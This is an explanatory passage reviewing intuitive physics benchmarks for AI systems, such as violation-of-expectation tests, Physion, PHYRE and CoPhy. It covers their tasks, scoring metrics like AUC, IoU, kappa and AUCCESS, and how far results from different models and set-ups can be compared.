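# Intuitive physics benchmarks for machines: the tasks, the metrics and how far their results can be compared

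## What intuitive physics benchmarks test

Intuitive physics is the everyday grasp, without equations, of how objects move, persist, support one another and collide. A small child who has never heard of gravity expects a dropped cup to fall and a toy behind the sofa to still be there. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) describe it as the expectation that objects will not pop in and out of existence, pass through obstacles, or change shape or colour for no reason. An intuitive physics benchmark is a fixed collection of scenes, usually short videos, with a question about each scene and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how much intuitive physics an artificial intelligence (AI) system has. Most of the scenes come from a physics simulator, which also supplies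 the correct answers.

The tests have their roots in psychology. Some build on the finding that infants look longer at an event that breaks a physical rule than at a similar event that obeys it. Psychologists still argue about why, and *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reviews the debate. Other tests grew out of studies of how adults judge piles of blocks. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013), 13 people rated 60 towers of ten blocks each, from 1 to 7, on whether they would fall. People matched the true answer, which came from a physics simulator, only 66% of the time, but their mistakes were systematic. The study also ran the simulator many times per tower with the blocks slightly out of place (typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side) and with tiny random pushes. The average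 of these noisy runs correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for the exact simulation. For example, one delicately balanced tower stayed up in the exact simulation, but both people's ratings and the noisy simulations put it among the most likely to fall.

For a scene like that tower, a benchmark's right answer can come from the physics or from what a sensible person would expect. Most machine benchmarks score answers against the physics and report human scores alongside, so a system can beat people on such a test without judging scenes the way people do.

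Battaglia and colleagues also asked people which way the same sort of tower would fall, and in other experiments they made some blocks ten times as heavy as the rest. Each change tested a slightly different ability, and the machine benchmarks vary in much the same way.

### Five tasks on one scene

*A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics* (Duan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) still provides the most convenient classification of the field. It sorts 30 studies into five tasks and a remaining group. One scene from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), in which a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick, can illustrate all five tasks.

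In *interaction outcome prediction*, a video stops before the outcome is visible, and the viewer or model answers a yes-or-no question about what will happen, such as whether a ball will touch a brick. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests people and machines on whether two marked objects will touch before everything comes to rest, across eight kinds of scene, from dominoes to draped cloth. This question is useful because contact can stand in for other facts, such as whether a tower fell or a bowl caught a ball.

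*Trajectory prediction* starts from the same cut-off video but requires the ball's position at every later moment. This is a much stricter test, because a system can correctly predict that the ball will hit the brick and still be very wrong about where it goes next. Most systems use a rollout, which predicts step by step, starting each step from the previous prediction, so an error before the collision affects everything after it.

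In *property inference*, the system also sees the collision and is asked about something that no single frame shows, such as how heavy the brick is or how slippery the path is. Duan and colleagues separate observable properties (size, shape, speed) from latent ones like mass and friction, which become apparent only when objects interact. Even an interaction may not be enough to determine them, since a brick that barely moves may be heavy or may be sitting on a rough surface.

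In *visual state generation*, the system has to produce the missing video frames in which the ball reaches the brick. It has to get the brick, the path and the shadows right as well as the motion.

*Violation-of-expectation (VoE) detection* borrows from the infant studies. The system receives two complete clips, one in which the ball hits the brick and changes course and another in which it passes straight through. The tester checks whether the impossible clip produces higher surprise, a measure of how badly a video fits the system's expectations, usually its prediction error. Bordes and colleagues add two clips without the brick, where rolling straight on is correct and a sudden change of course is impossible. A system therefore can't pass by always giving one kind of ending higher surprise.

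What the system sees matters as much as the question. Outcome prediction, trajectory prediction and visual state generation hide the ending, whereas property inference and VoE detection show it. A good score on VoE detection is evidence that a system can detect a violation of physics after it happens, but weaker evidence that it can predict how an event will end.

The survey's remaining category, "Others", contains counterfactual questions (would the ball have reached the wall if the brick had not been there?) and unusual tasks such as recovering the equations of motion from video. Testers often ask the counterfactual questions in words, but in principle they could do the same for any of the five tasks, so question answering is better thought of as a test format than as a sixth task.

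The survey's classification has flaws. Many of the studies have two labels, and VoE detection is arguably a testing method, while the other four are abilities. The mix of work has also changed since the survey, in which 14 of the 30 studies involved property inference and only four involved VoE detection, now one of the more active areas of the field. The survey also leaves out tasks in which the system acts. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 benchmarks and separated passive ones from interactive ones such as PHYRE, a puzzle in which the player places a ball so that two objects end up touching. Still, the classification is useful because each of the five tasks requires its own form of answer, which a tester has to know first.

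### The kinds of system under test

Five kinds of system turn up in these benchmarks, and they differ mainly in what they put out.

An *object-based simulator* keeps an explicit list of objects, with their shapes, positions and speeds, and computes how the list changes over time. Examples include the noisy simulator of Battaglia and colleagues and ADEPT, which, as *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes it, combines coarse object representations with probabilistic physical inference. Other simulators learn the rules of motion from examples. These systems produce trajectories directly, and outcomes can be computed from them. Bear and colleagues, for example, checked whether the two objects ended up within a set distance of each other. The learned simulators in that study received the true state of every object from the software that made the videos. This information isn't available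 for real scenes, so their scores can't be fairly compared with those of systems that start from pixels.

A *pixel predictor* fills in missing or future video as pixels. The usual example is VideoMAEv2, which Garrido and colleagues and Bordes and colleagues both tested. A *latent predictor* instead predicts an internal representation of that video, which is a long list of numbers. In Meta's V-JEPA, an encoder turns video into this representation, and a predictor uses the visible part to predict the representation of a hidden part. The two are trained together, which lets the encoder drop unpredictable detail. Neither kind of model outputs a yes-or-no answer, but the tester can measure its surprise without further training by comparing its prediction with what the video actually contains.

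*Video generators* make new video from text, an image or a clip, so visual state generation is their natural task. They do not output judgements of clips, but *LikePhys* (2025) tests VoE detection in diffusion models, the common type that produces video by removing noise in steps. The tester adds noise to a possible clip and to an impossible one and measures how well the model removes it from each. The difference is a proxy for which clip is more likely under the model.

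A *multimodal language model*, such as Google's Gemini, takes video frames and text as input and answers in text. It doesn't predict video that testers could compare with the real frames, so they have to ask it questions. Garrido and colleagues showed each model two clips and asked which was impossible, while Bordes and colleagues asked about one clip at a time.

The table gives what each kind of system can do as it stands.

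| | Outcome prediction | Trajectory prediction | Property inference | Visual state generation | VoE detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-based simulator | Yes, from the simulated positions | Yes | Yes, by fitting its settings to the video | Only with added rendering software | Yes, once it has the objects |
| Pixel predictor | Needs a readout | Needs software to track objects in its frames | Needs a readout | Yes | Yes |
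| Latent predictor | Needs a readout | Needs a readout | Needs a readout | No | Yes |
| Video generator | Yes, if someone inspects the result | Needs tracking software | Indirectly, by measuring the video it makes | Yes | Diffusion models, yes |
| Multimodal language model | Yes, by question | Poorly, as coordinates in text | Yes, by question | No | Yes, by question |

Some entries are less definite than they look. A generator doesn't output a value for friction, for instance, but a tester can measure how things slide in its videos. *WorldBench* (2026) similarly tests generated video against physical constants and material properties. The rows also overlap. Cosmos, a family of models from NVIDIA, makes video but predicts inside a compressed version of the frames, and Bordes and colleagues scored it by prediction error alongside V-JEPA.

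### The measures that recur

The 30 studies in the 2022 survey used more than a dozen measures. Duan and colleagues complained that the field had no agreed way of evaluating systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still describes evaluation as fragmented. Most evaluations rely on a few measures, though.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. It means little without the *chance level*, the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% when there are two answers and equally many cases of each. Designers balance the cases on purpose. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, a study of adults, 48 towers stood on a platform with a grey half and a white half, and 24 fell toward each half. Sample size also matters, because guessing can score well above or below chance on a small test. Bear and colleagues used 150 test clips per kind of scene, and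 random guessing on 150 clips will score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of attempts.

A baseline of 50% is sometimes too low. Garrido and colleagues ran untrained networks through the benchmarks, and these averaged 58.4% on one set of videos about support, presumably because something in the images revealed the answer. With language models, the wording of the questions can reveal it. In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) asked models the same questions with and without the video. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% from the text alone and 55.9% with the frames in order. Only the difference between those scores can count as use of the video.

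The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is for systems that give each video a plausibility score instead of a verdict. The accuracy of such a system depends on the threshold the tester picks to separate "possible" from "impossible". The ROC curve covers every threshold, plotting the share of possible videos correctly accepted against the share of impossible videos wrongly accepted. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen possible video scores higher than a randomly chosen impossible one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some papers, such as *IntPhys* (2018), instead report an error rate of 1 − AUC, where lower is better.

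*Mean squared error* (MSE) is for answers that are numbers. For $N$ predicted values $\hat{x}_i$ and true values $x_i$,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predicted and true values, which can be positions, masses or pixel brightness. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total. MSE also depends on the units and the scene, so an MSE on one dataset can hardly be compared with an MSE on another. It can be badly misleading on images. If a ball covers 1% of the frame, a prediction that leaves it out still gets nearly all the pixels right.

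*Intersection over union* (IoU) avoids that trap by looking only at the object. It divides the overlap of the predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$ by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 to 1, and its scores tend to be lower than people expect. Two equal squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, score 1/3. If the regions don't overlap, the score is 0 no matter how far apart they are.

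A *readout*, or probe, is a small classifier that a tester trains on a frozen model's internal features. It provides answers for a model that doesn't give them itself. Bear and colleagues fitted theirs on 1,000 labelled clips per kind of scene, then tested on the separate 150. The score depends on both the model and the readout. A low score may mean that the model lacks the information, or that the information is in a form that such a simple classifier can't use. A high score may mean that the readout learned a shortcut from the opening frames.

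### Choosing a task

It is best to start with the type of output a system produces, because that rules out some tasks. Bear and colleagues note that, in their field, asking for exact trajectories is not well posed for a model with no explicit objects, and comparing images is awkward for a model that doesn't generate them. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) roughly matches measures to outputs, with error on the relevant attribute for estimates of the present state, accuracy for answers to questions, rollout error for predictions of the future, and success rate for actions.

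After that it depends on what the tester wants to know.

- Does the system register one particular principle, such as that solid things do not pass through each other? VoE detection with matched pairs is the cleanest choice, since the two clips differ only in the event that breaks physics. For a bare pixel or latent predictor it is also the only task of the five that gives a physics score with no added parts.
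- Can it foresee events? Outcome prediction is easy to mark, and people can take the same test. It won't reveal how the system reached its answer.
- Does it get amounts right? Trajectory prediction suits a system that gives positions. Property inference is the better test if the system will have to push or lift things, where a wrong mass or friction does the damage.
- Does it make believable video? Visual state generation, obviously, but the tester should first find out whether footage of the same event exists to compare with. If it doesn't, there are benchmarks that work without it, such as *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), which takes physical measurements from the generated clip.
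- Can it act sensibly? None of the five tasks covers this, and an interactive benchmark like PHYRE is the place to look.

Comparing different kinds of system is harder because some need an extra part or a different procedure. Contact prediction and matched pairs are both reasonable compromises. Contact prediction works for nearly every system if the tester accepts readouts for those that need them. Matched pairs need no readout, but a language model answers a question while a predictor supplies an error, so a gap between their scores may come from the procedure as much as from their grasp of physics. Matched pairs still seem the better starting point for testing V-JEPA against Gemini, provided the tester reports the wording of the question with the score.

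## Predicting the outcome of an interaction

Outcome prediction is the simplest of the five tasks to run because it has only a few possible answers and is scored by counting the correct ones. A test takes five steps.

1. Simulate or film an event and record how it ended.
2. Cut the clip while the outcome is still open but a careful viewer has enough information to predict it.
3. Ask a question with a fixed set of answers. "Will the tower fall?" has two, while "Which of these four ways will it fall?" has four, which lowers the chance level to 25%.
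4. Collect the answers. People press a button and a multimodal language model replies in text, but a pixel predictor or latent predictor needs a readout.
5. Compare the answers with the recorded outcomes and report the accuracy next to the chance level.

Steps 2 and 4 cause most of the problems, because a badly placed cut or a readout that helps too much can change the score a lot even if the model stays the same.

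### From block towers to Physion

The first machine versions used the block-tower task that Battaglia and colleagues had given to people. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (2016), Lerer, Gross and Fergus simulated small towers of wooden blocks in a game engine and trained neural networks to predict from an image whether each tower would fall. The networks did about as well as people on photographs of real blocks. Two years later, Groth, Fuchs and colleagues released *ShapeStacks*, a set of 20,000 simulated stacks made from a variety of shapes.

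Towers are a narrow test, partly because they cover only one kind of event, falling. Melnik and colleagues class ShapeStacks as a benchmark in which a single frame shows everything relevant about the objects. A network can therefore do well by recognising what unstable stacks look like, without working out how anything would move.

Physion, from 2021, was an attempt to fix both problems. Bear and colleagues built eight kinds of scenario: rows of dominoes, stacks that may topple (support), pairs of objects that may collide, containers, dropped objects, objects attached to one another (link), rolling or sliding objects, and cloth that drapes over things. They used plain toy blocks so that a system couldn't rely on knowing, for example, that cups usually sit on tables. Each clip runs for 5 to 10 seconds, but the viewer sees only the first 1.5. One object is red, another is yellow, and in most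 scenes a third object sets things moving. The viewer must predict whether the red object will touch the yellow one, which happens in half of the test clips.

Bear and colleagues also collected answers from 800 people, 100 for each scenario. Each person saw ten practice clips with feedback, then all 150 test clips for that scenario without feedback. The study excluded 112 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and the rest were 71% accurate. People did better on rolling than on links or cloth.

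To test a model, the tester either trains it on the benchmark's own videos or takes a pretrained one, then freezes it, fits a readout, and scores the model and readout together on the test clips. Bear and colleagues used logistic regression as the readout, which converts a weighted sum of the model's features into a probability of contact.

The readout can have three kinds of input, and comparing them is one of the more useful ideas in the study:

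- features from the visible 1.5 seconds only
- those features plus the model's own prediction of what comes next
- features from the whole movie, ending included

The third version, which shows the whole movie, tests whether a model can detect contact, so scores on it can't be compared with human prediction scores. But it helps show why a model fails. A model that does badly even with the whole movie probably can't represent contact in a usable form, whereas one that does well only with the whole movie can recognise contact but not predict it.

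### What Physion found in 2021

The study tested eleven models. Three received the true positions of the particles making up every object, taken from the simulator, and the other eight received pixels.

The particle models came close to human accuracy on many scenarios, and one of them, DPI, reached the human level across all eight. The other two, which don't group particles into objects as DPI does, scored at chance on dominoes, where the outcome depends on a series of collisions between objects.

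None of the pixel models came near human accuracy. The weakest, SVG, learned to predict future frames without representing objects and scored close to chance. Models that represented objects did better, and those with encoders pretrained to classify ordinary photographs did best. Among these encoders, Transformers beat convolutional networks by an estimated 6.7 percentage points.

Adding the pixel models' own predictions to the readout made no measurable difference, so the models' above-chance scores must have come from cues in the opening 1.5 seconds. Giving the readout features from the whole movie raised accuracy by an estimated 9.4 points, showing that the features carried some information about contact.

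Bear and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was extracting physical structure from video. That seems right, but the particle models were even given the shape of surfaces that no camera could see, so their success doesn't show that better vision alone would close the gap.

### Where scores stand now

Pixel models have since matched human accuracy on average. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models of the same size on all 1,200 Physion test clips: the latent predictor V-JEPA 2, the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2, and DINOv2, which was trained on still images. They trained eight readouts per model, each from a different random start, and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

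| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collide | 83.8 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| Contain | 80.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| Support | 80.3 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Roll | 75.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 87.7 |
| Link | 75.6 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Drop | 69.7 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Drape | 60.9 | 55.5 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 44.8 | 57.5 | 68.7 |
| All | 73.2 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 74.2 |

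V-JEPA 2 scores one point below people here, but the human figure is uncertain. Bear and colleagues reported 71% in 2021, which would put V-JEPA 2 ahead. With 1,200 clips, a score of 73% also has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. These results therefore show only that V-JEPA 2 is about level with people on average.

The average hides large differences between scenarios. V-JEPA 2 scores almost 12 points above people on links and almost 12 below them on rolling, although Li and colleagues warn that some of the rolling clips are sensitive to how the software rendered them. Dominoes are still hard, and VideoMAEv2 scores below chance on them.

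The readout also affects these scores. Li and colleagues used a small four-layer neural network, which is more powerful than the logistic regression used in 2021, so better models alone don't explain the rise in scores since then. The readout also scored much higher on its own training clips than on new ones (90.6% against 73.2% for V-JEPA 2), which suggests it had partly memorised them.

Many recent papers report a "Physion score" on only part of the benchmark, often using version 1.5, which has better rendering and more plausible simulations. *VideoREPA* (2025), a study on making generated video more physically plausible, used only the roll and contain scenarios. *MiMaAlign* (2026) used link, roll, contain and dominoes, and *Time-JEPA* (2026) used seven scenarios, leaving out cloth. The choice of scenarios can raise a model's score by more than six points over its score on the full benchmark.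 In the table above, VideoMAEv2 averages 74.1% on roll and contain, 66.4% on the four scenarios in *MiMaAlign* and 67.7% on all eight.

### Choices that change the score

If a test clip is cut too late, the answer is already on screen. Li and colleagues found that in 3.2% of Physion's test clips the contact had already happened by the cut. That share is small, but those clips reward systems for seeing the outcome instead of predicting it. If a clip is cut too early, nobody could know the answer. Bear and colleagues included some clips like this on purpose, because a model that gets them right may be using a shortcut. Papers also differ in how much of the clip they show, which makes a score hard to interpret without its cut time. The original test shows 1.5 seconds, whereas *Time-JEPA* uses four frames 150 milliseconds apart, which cover less than half a second. For fast collisions, it repeats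 the opening frame three times and adds one later frame, presumably to stop before the impact.

A test should have an even split of yes and no answers within each type of scene, as well as over the whole set. If red touches yellow in 80% of the scenes with a ramp and 20% of the scenes without one, a readout can score 80% by detecting ramps, even though the whole set is balanced. Li and colleagues divided Physion into 45 finer types and found gaps of up to 52 points between models on the same type. On one arrangement of dominoes, the still-image model scored 95% and VideoMAEv2 scored 43%. Some visual feature of the arrangement is a likelier explanation for this gap than a much better understanding of the dominoes by a model trained on still images.

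A readout can score well by using static cues, and the classic example is tower height. In a carelessly made dataset, the tall towers fall and the short ones stand, so a readout can predict the outcome by counting blocks. A simple check is to train the same readout on the first frame alone. If the score barely drops, motion isn't contributing much. DINOv2, which learned only from still images, came within a point of VideoMAEv2, which also suggests that motion contributed little. However, the readout saw eight frames and could have picked up some motion by comparing them.

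In the standard procedure, the readout learns from labelled clips of the same scenarios that appear in the test, so it may learn facts about, say, Physion's dominoes that have little to do with the frozen model. *Time-JEPA* describes a stricter version that leaves the test scenario out of the readout's training. It also picks the readout's settings by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training clips to see which setting works best, and uses the test clips only once, at the end. This design is better for finding out whether a model's features capture something general. Its scores will usually be lower, and they don't belong in the same table as scores from the standard procedure.

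When Li and colleagues trained the same readout from two different random starts, the two versions gave different answers on about 16% of the clips, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. One run is therefore usually enough to estimate a model's accuracy, but it doesn't reliably show which clips the model gets right.

### Agreement with people

To check whether a system also judges scenes as people do, mistakes included, Bear and colleagues used two further measures.

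The first metric is the Pearson correlation between the model's output and the average human response across all the clips in a scenario. It takes into account how divided people were, so a model should be less confident about a clip on which 55% of people said yes than about one on which 95% did. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

The second is *Cohen's kappa*, which counts how often two judges give the same yes-or-no answer and corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

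$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each answered at random but kept their usual rate of yes answers. If both say yes half of the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and agreement on 75% of clips gives a kappa of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on every clip and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

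In 2021 the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, but none fully matched the pattern of a typical person. The 2026 results suggest that high accuracy doesn't guarantee human-like answers. Li and colleagues compared the majority vote of V-JEPA 2's eight readouts with the majority vote of about 100 people per clip. The two disagreed on 26.4% of clips (kappa 0.48). When they split the people into two random halves, the halves' majority votes disagreed on only 4.8% of clips (kappa 0.91).

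That contrast is real but probably overstated. A majority vote of 50 people cancels out individual mistakes, so two such votes will agree far more often than two single people would. Bear and colleagues compared each model with individual participants and used agreement between pairs of people as the baseline, which is a fairer test of whether a model could pass for a person. The two kinds of kappa shouldn't appear in the same table because one measures agreement with a majority vote and the other with individuals.

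The models also agree with people more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. In that case, two judges who are each right about 74% of the time would agree on roughly 61% of clips. V-JEPA 2 and the human majority agreed on 73.6%, so they share some mistakes. The models share more mistakes with each other. Of the clips that at least one of two models got wrong, both models got 41% wrong on average, compared with 26% when a model was paired with the human majority.

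On the clips that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%. Choosing clips by human failure guarantees a low human score, and V-JEPA 2's score is about what random guessing would give, so the gap is not good evidence that the model predicts better than people. Li and colleagues make much the same point.

Low agreement with human judgments is a serious failing in a model of human thinking. For a robot that has to predict whether a stack will fall, accuracy matters more, but an engineer would still want to know that the robot will make mistakes where people don't expect them.

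### When the system has to bring the outcome about

In every test so far, the system only watches. In *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), it is given an outcome and must find an action that produces it. The puzzles take place in a two-dimensional simulated world with gravity, a little friction and simple objects such as balls and bars. The system chooses the position and size of one ball in the easier tier, PHYRE-B, and of two balls in the harder tier, PHYRE-2B. The simulation then runs without further interference, and the system succeeds if two particular objects touch for at least three seconds. After a failure, the world resets and the system can try again, up to 100 times.

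Each tier has 25 templates, each with 100 variants. A *within-template* test uses new variants of templates that the system has trained on, while a *cross-template* test uses templates it has never seen.

Since random placement eventually solves many puzzles, the score has to reward speed. Bakhtin and colleagues call theirs AUCCESS:

$$\mathrm{AUCCESS} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = \ln(k+1) - \ln(k)$$

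Here $s_k$ is the share of puzzles that the system solves within $k$ attempts. The weights fall from 0.693 for the first attempt to 0.095 for the tenth and 0.010 for the hundredth. They sum to $\ln 101$, or about 4.615, because the logarithms cancel in pairs.

An agent that solves every puzzle on exactly its tenth attempt has $s_k = 0$ for the first nine attempts and $s_k = 1$ from the tenth onwards. The numerator is then $\ln 101 - \ln 10 = 2.313$, and dividing by 4.615 gives a score of 0.501. In general, an agent that always succeeds on attempt $n$ scores $1 - \ln n / \ln 101$, so always needing a second attempt lowers the score from 1 to 0.85.

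However, an agent that solves half of the puzzles at the first attempt and never solves the others also scores 0.50. The whole curve of $s_k$ distinguishes these two agents, so it is worth reporting alongside the single number. For the same reason, Melnik and colleagues are not quite right that agents needing more than ten attempts "on average" score below 50%. This holds if every puzzle takes more than ten attempts, but an agent that solves many puzzles at the first attempt and a few very slowly can average more than ten attempts and still score above 50%.

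PHYRE papers usually report AUCCESS as a percentage. On PHYRE-B, random placement scored about 13%. The main learned baseline, DQN, uses a network to rank 10,000 candidate placements by how likely they are to work, then tries them in order. It scored 77.6% within templates but only 36.8% across them. A version that kept learning during the test reached 56.2% across templates. That score is somewhat flattering because the agent's first attempt at a late puzzle could draw on up to 100 attempts at each earlier one.

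By the end of 2023, according to Melnik and colleagues, the best scores on PHYRE-B were 86% within templates and 56% across them. The best cross-template score only matched that of the 2019 agent that learned during the test. Most later papers compared their results with the weaker DQN, which makes progress look larger than it was.

### Language models on PHYRE

Multimodal language models are bad at giving exact coordinates, so *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) divided the picture into a 5×5 grid and offered five ball sizes, which makes 125 possible moves. It gave 17 models ten attempts at each of 1,000 PHYRE-B puzzles and showed them the result of each failed attempt. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 23.1%. Random moves solved 7.6%, and several models did no better.

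When the testers also asked for a prediction of what the move would do, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 2.5% to 12.9%, while o3's fell to 21.4%. A reported score for one model with one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

These are success rates after ten attempts, so they can't be compared directly with AUCCESS scores. Assuming that the model would solve nothing more in attempts 11 to 100 gives a lower limit on its AUCCESS. For o3 that limit is about 17%, a little above the score of the 2019 random agent. The comparison is still rough, since some puzzles probably have no solution among the 125 moves.

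In a follow-up from the same group, *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) used an 8×8 grid with eight sizes and a different selection of test puzzles. The score for o3 rose to 30.8% and the score for random moves to 10.8%, which shows how much the set-up matters. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, by trial and error on PHYRE and on I-PHYRE, a set of puzzles in which the player removes blocks at the right moments. With a second trained model to predict the result of each candidate move, Qwen2.5-VL's score on PHYRE rose from 10.1% to 45.6%. The general-purpose models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score much higher.

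It is less clear that the small model learned physics in general. After training on PHYRE alone, it scored 28.9% on I-PHYRE, slightly below its untrained score of 32.4% and far below the 53.3% that random moves achieved. Training on I-PHYRE alone raised its I-PHYRE score to 86.7%, but it then scored 8.3% on PHYRE. Training on both, however, raised its score in the game Angry Birds, which it had never practised, from 20.6% to 45.6%, though that test has only 34 levels. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models improved on the task they practised but didn't reliably carry the skill over to related tasks, even when these looked similar and followed the same physical principles.

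## Predicting trajectories

In trajectory prediction, the system's answer is a path rather than a yes or no. The tester gives the system the opening of an event, either as a few video frames or as the true positions and velocities from a simulator. The system then predicts a rollout, one step at a time until the end of the clip, and the tester compares each step with the true path. Some video generators instead produce all the later frames together, and the tester has to find the objects in those frames before comparing their paths.

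Three opening frames are a sensible minimum for predicting the path of anything already in motion. One frame shows a ball's position, two give its velocity, and three give its acceleration.

### Measuring the error

Trajectory prediction has no standard measure. The survey by Duan and colleagues lists seven trajectory studies, and no measure appears in more than three of them.

Mean squared error (MSE), the simplest choice, averages the squared distance between the predicted and true positions over all objects and steps. Some authors also divide by the number of coordinates, which halves the score in two dimensions. MSE also rewards hedging. Suppose a block is equally likely to land one metre to the left or one metre to the right. Predicting either side gives an expected squared error of 2 m², while predicting the middle, where the block never lands, gives only 1 m².

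The *mean Euclidean prediction error* is the plain distance between the predicted position $\hat{p}$ and the true position $p$, averaged over the $K$ objects at step $t$:

$$\mathrm{MEPE}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{p}_{k,t} - p_{k,t}\rVert$$

It is easier to interpret because it is in metres or pixels, not their squares, but it ignores the shape of the path. A prediction that runs smoothly 10 cm to one side of the true path scores the same as one that jumps about but always stays 10 cm away.

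Both measures compare positions at the same moment, so a ball that follows exactly the right path half a second late is wrong at every step. The *modified Hausdorff distance* ignores timing. It treats the two paths as sets of points, $A$ and $B$, and measures how far each point is from the nearest point on the other path:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{MHD} = \max\{d(A,B),\, d(B,A)\}$$

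This metric suits questions about an object's route, but it gives a perfect score of 0 even when the predicted ball travels the correct route backwards.

To separate errors of vision from errors of physics, Watters, Tacchetti and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Interaction Networks*, used an *inverse normalised loss*:

$$\frac{L_{\text{bound}}}{L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's error, and $L_{\text{bound}}$ is the error that remains when a true physics engine makes the predictions from the output of the model's visual component. A score of 1 means that the learned physics adds no error. The score does not show the absolute size of the error, so 0.5 could mean an error of two millimetres against a bound of one, or two metres against a bound of one.

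When the prediction is an image, the tester can outline each object in the predicted and true frames and average the intersection over union (IoU) of the outlines, or masks. IoU reflects an object's shape as well as its position, but the same position error lowers the score more for a small object than for a large one. A sideways error of five pixels gives an IoU of 0.33 for a square 10 pixels wide and 0.90 for one 100 pixels wide. IoU also doesn't detect motion that leaves the outline unchanged, such as a plain ball spinning.

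More than one measure is usually worth reporting. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), seven video generators had similar trajectory errors in a test of inertia, with a root mean squared error (the square root of MSE) between about 0.35 and 0.41. But their errors in final position varied more, and some generated objects visibly turned back.

### The first learned simulators

Many methods in this area go back to *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016). Its network received the objects' true states instead of video. One part computed the effect of one object on another, given the relation between them, such as a spring. A second part added up the effects on each object and predicted its velocity one millisecond later. The network applied the same two parts to every object and pair, so it could handle scenes with more or fewer objects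 than it had trained on.

The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted velocity.

| System | Assuming constant velocity | Ordinary neural network | Interaction Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies attracting by gravity | 82 | 79 | 0.25 |
| Balls bouncing in a box | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.0020 |
| String falling on an obstacle | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.0011 |

Each ball collided on less than 1% of the steps and otherwise moved in a straight line. Assuming constant velocity was therefore right on more than 99% of steps, even though it never predicts a bounce. An average over such steps is weak evidence of whether a model understands collisions.

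The study also ran the network for 1,000 steps, feeding each predicted velocity back in as input. The predicted trajectories usually looked as realistic as the true simulation, but they didn't always follow the same path, because tiny errors grew quickly. Adding noise to the training data made these long rollouts look slightly more realistic without clearly changing the one-step error, so a one-step score is a weak guide to the quality of long predictions.

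The Visual Interaction Network of 2017 applied the same idea to video. Its input was six frames, each 32 pixels wide, of coloured balls moving in front of a photograph. Watters and colleagues trained it to predict eight steps and tested it over 50. After 50 steps, its average error as a share of the frame's width was 0.8% for balls attracting each other by gravity, 4.6% for balls joined by springs and 15.1% for billiards.

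Those figures need a baseline because a distance has no built-in chance level. If the balls are equally likely to be anywhere in the frame, always guessing the middle gives an average error of about 38%. A standard recurrent network did no better than that on billiards, with an error of 39.1% after 50 steps.

Which model did better depended on the horizon, meaning how far ahead the test looks. On billiards, a version of the network that started from the true states had a smaller error than the video version after eight steps (0.9% against 1.6%) but a larger one after 50 (19.9% against 15.1%). Watters and colleagues suggest that the video version had learned to handle noise from its visual component, which made it less sensitive to its own errors later.

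### Changing the starting state

In *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019), a system first watches six seconds of an event, such as a tower falling. It then sees the starting frame of the same scene with one object moved or removed, and has to predict where everything will go. The first event can reveal hidden properties that a single frame can't show, and these stay the same in the second event. One block may be ten times as heavy as another, for instance, or gravity may pull slightly sideways.

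The benchmark has about 300,000 simulated experiments with towers, bouncing balls and collisions. For each set-up, the designers made sure that at least two combinations of hidden properties would lead to clearly different paths, so a system that ignores the first video will often be wrong.

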